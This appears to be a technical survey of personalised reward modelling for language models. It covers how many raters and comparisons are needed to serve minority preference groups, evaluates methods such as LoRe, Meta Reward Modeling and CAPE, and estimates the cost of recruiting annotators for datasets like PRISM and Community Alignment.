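A developer who knows which raters belong to a group can apply the bound to that group alone. Among 1,000 random raters, about 20 would come from a 2 per cent group. If each rater makes one comparison and the variances are the same, the group's bound is 0.21, ten times the population's. With 100 raters making ten comparisons each, about two would come from the group, and its bound would exceed 1, the largest possible loss. Lowering the group's bound to 0.020 would take about 50,000 random raters, or 1,000 recruited directly from the group.

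### The chance of missing a group altogether

A random sample may contain nobody from a small group. If the group makes up a fraction $s$ of the population, the probability that $m$ random raters include none of its members is $(1-s)^m$.

| Group's share of people | None among 20 raters | None among 60 | None among 100 | Raters for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 37% | 299 |
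| 2% | 67% | 30% | 13% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 29 |

The last column is close to $3/s$. Including only one member is a very low standard, though. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least ten people from a 2 per cent group, the developer needs nearly 800 raters.

Some reward models still rely on very few people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. They were not a random sample of users, but even 20 randomly chosen users would include no one from a 2 per cent group about two times out of three. With the variances above, no number of comparisons from those 20 could bring the bound below 0.15.

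A sample of raters that includes nobody from a minority group can still capture some of that group's preferences. If a 2 per cent group wants shorter answers and 30 per cent of everyone else mildly prefers them too, the raters' comparisons will still show that length matters. A preference is lost entirely only if nobody outside the group shares it.

### Why one comparison cannot fit a rater's weights

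One comparison per rater works for measuring how well a finished model does on average, but not for fitting personal rewards. With 32 features, each rater has 32 weights, and a single choice shows only which side of one boundary those weights lie on.

Adding more such raters wouldn't help, because other people's comparisons can't determine one person's weights, and raters who each make so few comparisons reveal little about the shared features. The lower bound of Park and colleagues and the result of Wang and colleagues hold for the same reasons.

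The first bound covers a model fixed in advance, so it doesn't show this conflict. Barreto and colleagues' second bound covers a model chosen by training. It replaces $g$ with $\ln(2|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$ is the number of models needed to approximate every permitted model to within $\alpha$. If training fits $d$ weights for each of $m$ raters, this logarithm grows roughly in proportion to $md$. Since the logarithm is divided by $m$, recruiting more raters no longer brings the bound down to zero.

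Barreto and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating adaptation as part of the model. The model fits each person's weights to $\hat n$ of their comparisons, then predicts another of their choices. Training then selects only the shared features, so the number of permitted models no longer grows with the number of raters. But $n=1$ now means $\hat n+1$ comparisons from each person. With $\hat n=30$, a budget of 1,000 comparisons covers 32 people, and about half of random samples of that size include nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population.

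They also give a more explicit bound for logistic regression on embeddings (lists of numbers) of the user, the prompt and the two answers, joined end to end. It falls as $1/\sqrt m$, but such a model can't personalise much. The user's embedding adds the same amount whatever the answers contain, so the model can't represent both a person who wants short answers and one who wants long ones.

A developer can divide the budget between the two purposes. Saravanan and colleagues have such a design in mind, with most labels being single anonymous choices and a smaller subset of raters answering repeatedly. To support feature learning, that subset needs to include people from the minority, and its raters need to answer many different questions instead of the same one twice. If everyone agrees, none of this is worth doing, because Barreto and colleagues show that a personalised model's best case is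 then no better than a pooled model's, and that it will generally need more comparisons.

### The reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues built a model with the same basic form as Park and colleagues' model, with $d$ shared features and $d$ personal weights for each rater. They started from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, and replaced its last layer with $d$ outputs, one per feature. Training adjusts the whole network and the raters' weights together. For a new rater, the developer again fits only that rater's weights, using ordinary logistic regression.

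The developer has to choose $d$. If it is too small, the features can't express everybody's tastes, but if it is too large, the model can learn a separate reward for each rater, with features that are no use to anyone else.

### Thirteen simulated tastes

Barreto and colleagues used formulas to simulate the users in their main experiments. They took about 60,000 prompts with pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its proportion of adverbs and its number of alliterations. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, with equal strength, and always picked the answer with the higher total score across the properties. By default, a user had a 70 per cent chance of liking any given property. The model didn't see the 13 properties and had to learn its own features.

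Between 20 and 100 simulated raters supplied the training comparisons, and 500 other users served for testing. With 60 raters and 32 learned features, accuracy on the new users' choices depended on how many comparisons each had made:

| Comparisons by the new user | Accuracy | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | ±2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5% | ±1.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | ±0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5% | ±1.8 |
| 30 | 76.6% | ±7.9 |
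| 50 | 77.7% | ±3.3 |
| 70 | 78.4% | ±2.2 |
| 90 | 79.0% | ±1.7 |

A pooled reward model with no personal weights reached 62.6 per cent, so it served new users better than personal weights fitted to five comparisons or fewer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for treating a user's fitted weights as certain. This is presumably most harmful when the weights are based on only one to five choices. The gain from 30 comparisons to 90 is within the margin of error. Human users sometimes pick against their own taste, so they would probably need more than ten comparisons before their personal weights beat the pooled reward.

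These small numbers apply only to new raters. Training used 192,000 labelled comparisons, about 3,200 for each of the 60 raters.

Accuracy on new users rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. But Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion, so each rater made about the same number of comparisons, and 100 raters supplied five times as many in total as 20 did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. Testing that would require giving each of the 20 raters five times as many comparisons as each of the 100.

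The simulated population is also unusually favourable to minorities. Everyone cares equally about all 13 properties, so the same features serve people who like a property and people who dislike it, and no group cares about something that nobody else notices. The smallest eigenvalue in Park and colleagues' diversity condition is 84 per cent of what a perfectly even spread would give.

Some of the simulated users do have rare combinations of tastes. About 2 per cent, or roughly nine of the 500, dislike at least eight of the 13 properties. A random set of 60 raters includes none of them about a third of the time. The model may still serve them well, since about 30 per cent of raters dislike each property. Barreto and colleagues report only averages over all 500 users, so this is untested.

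In another test, the raters came from a population whose mix of likes and dislikes differed from the new users'. Accuracy fell for both models, but much less for the reward-feature model. One would hope for this result if the features are right and only the proportions of raters are wrong.

Better predictions also led to better choices of answer. For each test prompt, two larger Gemma models generated 40 candidate answers, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. With 30 comparisons per user, the reward-feature model's choice scored higher on the user's own formula more often than the pooled model's did, and this advantage grew with the number of candidates.

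### Other ways to adapt, with ten comparisons

Barreto and colleagues also gave several rival methods ten comparisons from each new user. One kept the pooled model's features and refitted only its last layer for each user. It reached 62.9 per cent, hardly better than the pooled reward. The researchers conclude that a model trained without distinguishing raters doesn't learn the features that separate them. The comparison is slightly uneven because this method had to fit 1,024 weights per user from ten choices, while the reward-feature model fitted 32.

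A version of Park and colleagues' method, with a small neural network between the frozen language model and the personal weights, did worse still. With ten comparisons per user, its accuracy was 55.4 per cent with three layers and 52.4 per cent with five. These networks were the only models also tested with 100 comparisons per user, which raised their accuracy to 57.1 and 56.2 per cent respectively. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the networks had too many parameters for so few examples. All 500 users seem to have judged the same ten or 100 pairs, so the shared layers would have been trained on very little variety despite the number of users.

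To test in-context personalisation, the researchers put ten of a user's past choices into a prompt and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance. When a simulated user chose according to GPT-4's helpfulness scores, Gemini was right 63.4 per cent of the time without examples and 62.0 per cent with ten. Evidently the examples made no difference and both models relied on their own judgement.

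The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. It included instructions to act as an "impartial judge" and "be as objective as possible", and it described the past choices as help with understanding the task. It didn't mention that they came from one person whose taste the model should imitate. Both models also date from 2024. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to infer a user's preferences from a few past choices. On a personalised version of the Chatbot Arena dataset, its accuracy was 59.8 per cent with one past comparison per user, 64.6 per cent with two and 72.7 per cent with three, with no further gain from a fourth. The studies used different data, so these figures don't show which method is better, but language models can evidently learn to use a few examples.

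### Reward models in place of people

To get closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues simulated users with existing reward models trained on human comparisons. They used eight models on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, a dataset built for testing personalisation. In each round, one model served as the new user and the others as the raters. With 50 comparisons for adaptation, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases.

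Each of these stand-ins reflects an average over many people, and they agreed on most pairs. The researchers therefore removed every pair on which two or fewer of the eight disagreed with the majority. This makes differences easier to see, but it leaves only nearly even splits and excludes the pairs on which only one or two stand-ins disagreed with the rest.

The best evidence from people comes from a concurrent study of the same architecture, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues found that fitting features and weights together is unstable because many combinations explain the data equally well, so they start training from a standard matrix factorisation of the recorded choices. They choose each question for a new user to reduce the remaining uncertainty about that user's weights, and 10 to 20 questions are then enough. Real users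 preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 per cent of the time.

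## Fitting a new person from a few comparisons: LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling

Shenfeld and colleagues needed 10 to 20 questions to fit each new user. LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling, two related methods, try to use fewer in some tests. Like the reward-feature model, both learn a few shared reward functions from earlier users and fit only the new user's weights on those functions. Their success therefore depends on how well the earlier users' tastes cover the new user's.

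### How LoRe fits a newcomer

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into a list $e(x,y)$ of 4,096 numbers. They leave that model unchanged and learn a matrix $A$ with $B$ rows, each of which defines one basis reward. Person $i$'s reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards,

$$r_i(x,y)=w_i\cdot A\,e(x,y),\qquad w_{i,b}\ge 0,\quad \sum_b w_{i,b}=1.$$

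Training fits $A$ and the weights of all the "seen" users together. When an unseen user arrives, the developer keeps $A$ fixed and finds the weights that make that person's few choices most probable. With five basis rewards, that leaves only four numbers to fit, because the weights must add up to 1. The researchers chose $B$ from a range of 2 to 50 by testing on held-out data.

The training loss averages over each person's comparisons and then sums these averages across people, so someone who makes 200 comparisons has no more influence than someone who makes 20. A group's influence on the basis rewards therefore depends on how many people it has, not how many comparisons they make.

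As in SharedRep-RLHF, the weights can't be negative, so a new person who wants short, cool answers needs at least one basis reward that already favours such answers.

### Nine comparisons, ten types of user

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts. Each simulated user's true reward is a randomly weighted average of the ten scores. They created 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users with nine each.

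In the most varied population, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of the unseen users' choices correctly, compared with 86.4 per cent for one pooled reward. In the least varied population, the figures were 96.1 and 93.1 per cent.

Nine comparisons probably reveal more about these simulated users than they would about real people. The simulated users never choose against their own scores, and every comparison pairs the answer a user likes best with the one they like least. Even in the most varied population, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so there are effectively ten types of user, and the nine comparisons are needed only to identify a new user's type. None of these types is rare, since each has about 100 seen users, who together supply about 4,500 training comparisons.

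The researchers then varied the number of comparisons from each new user, here and on two datasets of human choices. On all three, LoRe's accuracy rose steadily with more comparisons. Two rival methods, VPL and PAL, hardly improved. VPL uses a neural network to convert a user's comparisons into a code, while PAL describes a user as a mixture of prototypes. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's codes barely changed as comparisons were added.

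### A starting point for everyone

LoRe fits each newcomer's weights from scratch. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, also learns where the fitting should start. It adapts an earlier technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a model so that a few steps of further training suit it to a new task. Here, each user is a task. Training learns common starting weights $w_0$ and the shared rewards by repeating three steps:

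1. Start from $w_0$ and adjust the weights to one user with a single gradient step on a tenth of that user's comparisons:
$$w_i=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w_0).$$
2. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on the user's other comparisons.
3. Change $w_0$ and the shared rewards in the direction that reduces this loss.

The method thus trains a model to adapt to people from very little data. PRISM users have about six conversations each, and half of those are used for testing, so a tenth of a user's training data can hardly be more than one comparison.

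Step 3 also gives more weight to users who still have a high loss after step 1. It multiplies user $i$'s loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ by $\sigma\big((\mathcal{L}_i-\tau)/0.5\big)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in each batch. A loss 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and a loss 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

### Two sets of results for the same data

Both papers use the same two datasets of human choices and split the people at random into a seen and an unseen half. On Reddit summaries, there are 20 seen users, whose training data the researchers limited to 100 or 150 pairs each, and 20 unseen users with 50 pairs each. On PRISM, both halves have about 643 users, and Bose and colleagues count fewer than four examples for each. Accuracy on the unseen users' other choices was as follows:

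| Data | Results from | Pooled reward | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 100 pairs per seen user | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% | not tested |
| Reddit, 100 pairs per seen user | *One Adapts to Any* | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per seen user | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | not tested |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per seen user | *One Adapts to Any* | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
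| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | not tested |
| PRISM | *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |

On PRISM, LoRe beats the pooled reward by ten points in its own paper but trails it by one point in the later paper, which doesn't explain the difference. On Reddit, most of LoRe's lead disappears in the later paper because the pooled reward there is much better. To measure how much personal weights help, a developer should first make the pooled reward as good as possible.

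Meta Reward Modeling beats the pooled reward by about one point. The paper also reports slightly higher figures, such as 65.2 per cent on PRISM, but these use embeddings from a newer reward model, while the competing methods apparently use the older embeddings.

Even this lead probably does not come from personal tastes. With only one shared reward, a personal weight just rescales the scores, so everyone gets the same ranking of answers unless the weight is negative. Yet going from one shared reward to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference, so most of the method's accuracy must come from the shared rewards.

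The later paper repeated the test with different numbers of comparisons from each unseen user. Every method improved steadily as the number of comparisons grew, including VPL, which had hardly improved in LoRe's paper. LoRe needed more comparisons than the other methods to improve noticeably, and Meta Reward Modeling had its largest advantage with the fewest comparisons.

### The worst-served users

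*One Adapts to Any* also reports accuracy for the users with the lowest scores. Among unseen PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 37.9 per cent of choices correctly for the lowest-scoring tenth, 43.9 per cent for the lowest fifth and 53.2 per cent for the lowest half. The other methods did worse. At 37.9 per cent, the reward seems to get these people's preferences backwards.

But luck could produce the same figures, because selecting the users with the lowest test scores also selects those who happened to get the hardest test pairs. If the method's true accuracy were 64.9 per cent for every user, and each had ten test comparisons, then by the binomial distribution the worst tenth would average about 37 per cent, the worst fifth 44 per cent and the worst half 53 per cent, almost exactly as in the paper.

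The paper doesn't report how many test comparisons each person had. With fewer than ten, luck would spread the scores even more widely, but with many more, the low scores would be evidence of real differences. One could tell luck from real differences by testing the same people on a second set of comparisons and seeing whether the same ones do badly.

The extra weight on users with a high loss raised accuracy for the worst tenth by 0.7 points, less than the variation between random splits. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of each batch instead of the hardest half lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served users either, as would be expected if many of those users are inconsistent or unlucky.

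On Reddit, each person has nearly 1,900 test pairs, so random variation has little effect on each person's measured accuracy. But there are only 20 unseen users, so the worst tenth is two people. The paper reports accuracy below chance only for PRISM.

### Newcomers with rare tastes

Neither paper breaks down its results by how unusual a user's taste is or deliberately tests a taste that is absent from training. The simulated newcomers come from the same random distribution as the seen users, and the human newcomers are a random half of the same people. If two of the 40 Reddit annotators share a taste, both are left out of the seen half in about 24 per cent of splits. Absent tastes therefore turn up in the tests, but the average over 20 splits hides how well the methods handle them.

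A taste held by 1 per cent of PRISM's users would usually appear in training, shared by six or seven of the seen users. At fewer than four examples each, they would supply about 25 comparisons, which is very little data for learning a basis reward over 4,096 numbers. As with Park and colleagues' frozen features, a newcomer's own comparisons can't make up for what the basis lacks.

Both papers also excluded the people with the least data, namely Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 comparisons and PRISM users with fewer than six conversations. The PRISM cutoff removed about 14 per cent of the 1,500 participants. If people stop sooner when the answers don't suit them, these cutoffs would remove people with unusual tastes more often than others.

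Starting everyone from the same weights further disadvantages people with unusual preferences. Suppose $w_0$ gives warmth a weight of 2, the two answers in every comparison differ by 1 in warmth, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. A newcomer who shares the starting preferences needs no comparisons. If a newcomer always picks the cooler answer, each comparison in the first step lowers the weight by 0.088, so the weight is still 1.74 with three comparisons and takes 23 to become negative. More steps or larger ones would help, but they would also let a single careless click change an ordinary newcomer's reward.

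A stricter test would train on nine of PersonalLLM's ten reward models and use the tenth as the newcomer. Barreto and colleagues came close to this in their test on PersonalLLM, but they used 50 comparisons from the newcomer instead of nine comparisons.

### Choosing the questions

A developer can get by with fewer comparisons by asking only about what it can't already guess. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Instead of comparisons, they used direct questions about style, such as how much humour a person wants in an answer, from 1 to 5. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two answers.

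Their method, called CAPE, first learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences go together. People who want formal definitions, for instance, may tend to dislike a conversational tone. When a newcomer answers a question, CAPE updates its predictions for all the others. It can then choose the next question $c$ by its expected information gain,

$$H(z)-\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[H(z\mid v_c=v)\big],$$

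where $z$ stands for the user's hidden type, $v_c$ is the answer to question $c$, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The best question is the one whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the type most. A simpler rule asks about whichever preference is hardest to predict.

The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions. Language models played the users, who cared about only two to four of the 15 criteria CAPE could ask about. After CAPE asked five questions, another language model wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user, CAPE scored 77 to 87, depending on the subject. Answers based on the average profile from earlier users, with no questions asked, scored 72 to 82. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask its own questions scored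 lower than the average-profile method on three of the four subjects.

Choosing questions well contributes little to CAPE's success. Five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones, so adaptive selection saved one question per person. Predicting the answers to questions CAPE never asked mattered more. Without the learned links between preferences, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the user answered.

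Those links come from the population, so they are least reliable for someone who differs from it. Suppose 95 per cent of people who want detail also want worked examples. Once someone has asked for detail, their answer about examples has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a preference that divides people evenly. An adaptive method will therefore tend to ask about something else and give worked examples to the 5 per cent who don't want them. Asking a few questions at random would sometimes catch this, but would make the process slightly less efficient for everyone else.

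The experiment can't show how large this problem is, because Bose and colleagues excluded criteria that fewer than three users cared about. They also note that real users may be less consistent than simulated ones. Earlier users have to supply complete profiles, so other people have already done part of the work that newcomers are spared.

### Using what a person has written

A developer may also be able to skip comparisons if a newcomer has already written something. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) put a person's past writing, or a summary of it, into the prompt and have a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 64 candidate answers. A small neural network then picks one, using the language model's internal representations of the request, the person's profile and each candidate. The network uses the same weights for everyone.

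The network learns from texts that other people wrote. For each training prompt, it predicts a candidate's ROUGE-L score against the person's own text. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1 and is also the main test measure.

Ma and colleagues compared this network with methods fitted to each person, using reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Google. The fitted methods got labelled pairs from up to eight of each person's past interactions. The "preferred" candidate in each pair was the one closer to the person's own review, not one that a human had chosen. On Amazon, the network scored 0.264 without any such pairs, LoRe scored 0.250 with them, and the best method, which reads a person's labelled examples as context, scored 0.269. The network also beat LoRe on Yelp and Google.

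The most revealing test gave each person somebody else's fitted weights or examples. The score changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including the new network, so the choice among candidates hardly depended on the person. Ma and colleagues explain that the language model had already seen the person's profile when it wrote the candidates, so the methods only had to pick the best attempt.

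This could suit someone with a rare taste, because a profile can reveal a preference that nobody else in the training data shares. The language model must still detect that preference and use it, and the study groups results by how much a person had written, not by how unusual the writing was. More past writing generally helped. On rewording tweets, the score rose from 0.410 for people with fewer than ten past tweets to 0.446 for those with 50 to 99, but there was no clear trend on longer answers to questions.

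People's past writing also may not show what they want to read. Someone who writes long, chatty reviews may still prefer short answers from an assistant, but a measure of overlap with their reviews would count those answers as failures. Ma and colleagues leave a study with human judges for future work. A few comparisons from each person would show whether their preferences match their writing.

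## What it costs to collect comparisons from small populations: PRISM and Community Alignment

Every method so far needs comparisons from people who share the minority's taste, and a developer has to find and pay those people. For PRISM, a public dataset, a team led from the University of Oxford recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. For Community Alignment, another public dataset, Meta hired annotators through a data-labelling company at much higher rates.

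### How the two datasets recruited people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In Britain and the United States, Prolific supplied samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers ran a separate study in each country and allocated places so that no region dominated. All participants had to be fluent in English.

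Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held about six conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from the model they had liked best. The task took about 70 minutes.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected Community Alignment in two waves, in spring and autumn 2025 (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Annotators chose the best of four answers, first for prepared prompts and then for their own. The second wave targeted groups that the first had under-recruited. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks.

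| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 of birth, 38 of residence | Brazil, France, India, Italy, United States |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90, by country and education |

Both totals count one choice among several answers as one comparison. A choice among four answers gives three training pairs, each ranking the chosen answer above one of the others, but all three come from a single judgement.

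### The smallest groups

These datasets are large but contain very little data for some groups. The comparison counts below are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of people in each group by the dataset's median number of comparisons per person.

| Group | Dataset | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sikh | PRISM | 4 | 80 |
| Indigenous | PRISM | 8 | 150 |
| Middle Eastern or Arab | PRISM | 14 | 270 |
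| Non-binary | PRISM | 21 | 400 |
| Indigenous, Brazil | Community Alignment | 2 | 130 |
| Gender other than male or female, United States | Community Alignment | 5 | 340 |
| Black, Brazil | Community Alignment | 40 | 2,700 |

Groups get even smaller when they are defined by two or three attributes at once. Kirk and colleagues tried to match their British and American samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity together. A matching sample of 300 would have included only 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to include. Rebalancing cut the two samples to 243 and 230 people, and some categories were still about seven percentage points off the census.

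The published tables for Community Alignment break down annotators by one attribute at a time, so they don't show how many share a given age and ethnicity. If the two were independent, the dataset's 703 Brazilian annotators would include about three Black people aged 55 or over.

Leaving such people out can change which language model a developer chooses. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel picking the model its members rated highest on average. Panels of white participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but chose worse for people who weren't white.

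### Adding up the cost

Suppose a developer wants $C$ comparisons from a group that makes up a fraction $s$ of the recruitment pool, and each member makes $k$ of them. The developer needs $C/k$ members and has to screen about $C/(ks)$ people to find them. With hourly pay $w$, a platform fee $f$, and times $t$ for one comparison and $t_0$ for one screening, the cost is

$$(1+f)\,w\left(C\,t+\frac{C}{k\,s}\,t_0\right)+\text{translation}.$$

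To collect 3,000 comparisons at 30 per person, the developer needs 100 people from the group. If the group is 2 per cent of the pool, the developer would have to screen about 5,000 people to find them.

In August 2026, Prolific recommended paying at least $12 an hour and required at least $8. In November 2025, Prolific's pricing page, *Get expert human feedback, fast*, listed the usual fee as 42.8 per cent for companies and 33.3 per cent for academic and non-profit users. Tax may come on top of the fee.

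PRISM's participants made about one comparison every four minutes, including the time they spent on the survey and on writing prompts. At that pace and $12 an hour, a comparison costs 80 cents. If screening takes one minute, it costs 20 cents a person. The 3,000 comparisons cost $2,400, screening 5,000 people costs $1,000, and a company's fee brings the total to about $4,860.

| Group's share of the pool | People screened | Screening | Comparisons | Total with fee |
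|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $200 | $2,400 | $3,710 |
| 2% | 5,000 | $1,000 | $2,400 | $4,860 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $2,000 | $2,400 | $6,280 |
| 0.3% | 33,300 | $6,670 | $2,400 | $12,950 |

Screening 5,000 people finds 100 members on average. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least 100, the developer has to screen about 5,900. Some members will also decline to take part, and if half do, the developer has to screen twice as many people. Zhang and colleagues report that their vendor could usually invite the right mix of people but struggled to get them to complete the work.

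Pay can vary more than any of the factors above. At Community Alignment's hourly rates, the same 200 hours of comparisons would cost between $5,600 and $18,000. Prolific's fee includes demographic filters, so screening costs nothing extra if Prolific already records the attribute that defines the group.

No platform records whether someone likes short answers, and a developer can't assume that a recorded attribute, such as country, will predict what answers someone likes. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same five countries which answers they preferred, and found large differences within each country but little difference between countries on the main value dimensions.

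To find a group by its preferences, the developer has to screen people with comparisons. By the bound used earlier for sorting people, finding a 2 per cent group whose members choose consistently 90 per cent of the time takes about 12 disputed pairs per person. Screening 5,000 people would take 60,000 comparisons, or $48,000 before the fee. If the developer drops anyone who picks the majority's answer on all of the first three pairs, 73 per cent of the majority leave early, but only one minority member in a thousand does. This reduces the total to about 28,000 comparisons, which the developer can also use to train the majority's reward model.

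Translation is mostly a fixed cost, so it costs more per annotator when the group is small. Zhang and colleagues had professional translators put 1,146 prompts into each language, but they don't report the price. If a translator charges 15 cents a word and prompts average 20 words, translating them into one language would cost about $3,400, more than the pay for 3,000 comparisons.

Community Alignment's instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that managers could check the quality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not reflect places where people speak no English. Reaching those people would require translating the instructions as well as the prompts, and using checkers who read the language.

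### Data for testing

The developer also needs held-out comparisons from the group for testing. If the true accuracy is $a$, the 95 per cent margin of error from $n$ independent comparisons is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Measuring accuracy to within five percentage points takes 384 comparisons if the accuracy is 50 per cent, and 246 if it is 80 per cent. PRISM's 21 non-binary participants together supplied just about enough comparisons for such a test, leaving none for training. Community Alignment's two Indigenous Brazilian participants supplied an estimated 130, which at 50 per cent accuracy would give a margin of more than eight points even if the comparisons were independent.

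Testing whether the majority's preferences have overridden the group's requires pairs on which the two disagree. If they agree on 70 per cent of ordinary pairs, the developer has to collect about 1,280 comparisons to get 384 on which they disagree.

The test should also use people whose comparisons the developer didn't train on, or it won't measure how well the reward serves other members of the group. Collecting 400 comparisons at 30 per person takes 14 more people and about 700 more screenings, which adds roughly $660. Comparisons from the same person aren't independent, so if a fifth of the variation in accuracy is between people, the margin of error with 14 people is about 12 points instead of five.

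Asking more people for fewer comparisons each would narrow the margin. Finding one more member of a 2 per cent group costs $10 in screening, as much as 12 or 13 comparisons. At that ratio, the earlier formula for dividing a budget between raters and comparisons gives about seven comparisons per person. With 57 people at seven each, the margin is about seven points and the test costs around $1,270.

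### When there is nobody left to ask

When Kirk and colleagues recruited in 2023, only three countries had at least 5,000 people, the number to be screened, on Prolific who spoke fluent English and still lived where they were born. The United States had 36,205, Britain 33,678 and South Africa 6,584, which was everyone eligible in Africa. New Zealand had 389, Israel 272 and Iceland 11. These pools may be larger now, but in one the size of Israel's in 2023, a 2 per cent group would have about five members. To supply 3,000 comparisons, each would have to provide 600, which would take 40 hours.

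Even the largest pools run out of people when a group is defined by several attributes. At the census rate of 0.83 in 300, finding 100 young Black women would require sampling about 36,000 people, roughly everyone eligible in either the British or the American pool. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) notes that each added filter raises the cost and the collection time, and that going even modestly beyond two genders can make large-scale collection infeasible.

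Some people are hard to include even when they are on a platform. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with Community Alignment's software that they needed help by video call, and many of their annotations came in late or incomplete. If places for people over 65 take too long to fill, Prolific may give them to other age groups. Official data on ethnicity are scarce in France, so Zhang and colleagues had to use immigration status as a rough substitute and couldn't set targets for particular ethnic groups.

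Asking the few available members for more comparisons has limits too. PRISM kept answers to about 50 words, partly to avoid tiring people. It allowed conversations of up to ten turns, but far fewer continued past the required two. Some people will do much more than others. One Community Alignment annotator completed 249 conversations, against a median of 26. If a developer relies on one such person, the reward learned for the group will largely reflect that person's preferences.

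The requests also continue after one dataset is finished, because new language models write different kinds of answers and every new test needs fresh comparisons. Several developers may therefore contact the same few people every year. Hourly pay compensates them for their time, but as Kirk and colleagues note, the people who supply feedback don't usually share in the profits it helps produce.

Small numbers also make people easier to identify. Kirk and colleagues didn't balance their sample by gender in some countries because there were too few participants to do so without compromising their privacy. Linking each participant's records, which makes it possible to learn one person's taste, increases this risk.

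### Choosing answers that divide people

A developer who can't get more comparisons can make each one more informative. If all the candidate answers are warm and chatty, someone who wants short ones can't express that preference. This problem is common in ordinary data collection because developers draw the candidates independently from one or more language models, which tend to write similar answers.

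Zhang and colleagues measured the problem on everyday prompts, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Averaged across the models they tested, a set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent.

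A model was then asked to write all four answers together so that they would "represent diverse values". The Community Alignment paper calls this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values. Most of the answers in Community Alignment come from this method, with one ordinary answer added at the start of each conversation.

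For a group that prefers traditional answers, about 450 of 3,000 ordinary comparisons would include such an answer, compared with about 1,800 under the new method. Getting 1,800 the ordinary way would take 12,000 comparisons from 400 people, and screening 20,000 people to find them. The cost would rise from about $4,860 to $19,400. For survival values, the saving is less than half.

The effect on training was also large. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts, had GPT-4o pick the answer closest to a given value, and tuned Llama models on its choices. The table covers the 8-billion-parameter model, which was fine-tuned on the chosen answers and then trained with DPO. It shows how often GPT-4o judged the tuned model's answers closer to that value than the original model's.

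| Target value | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

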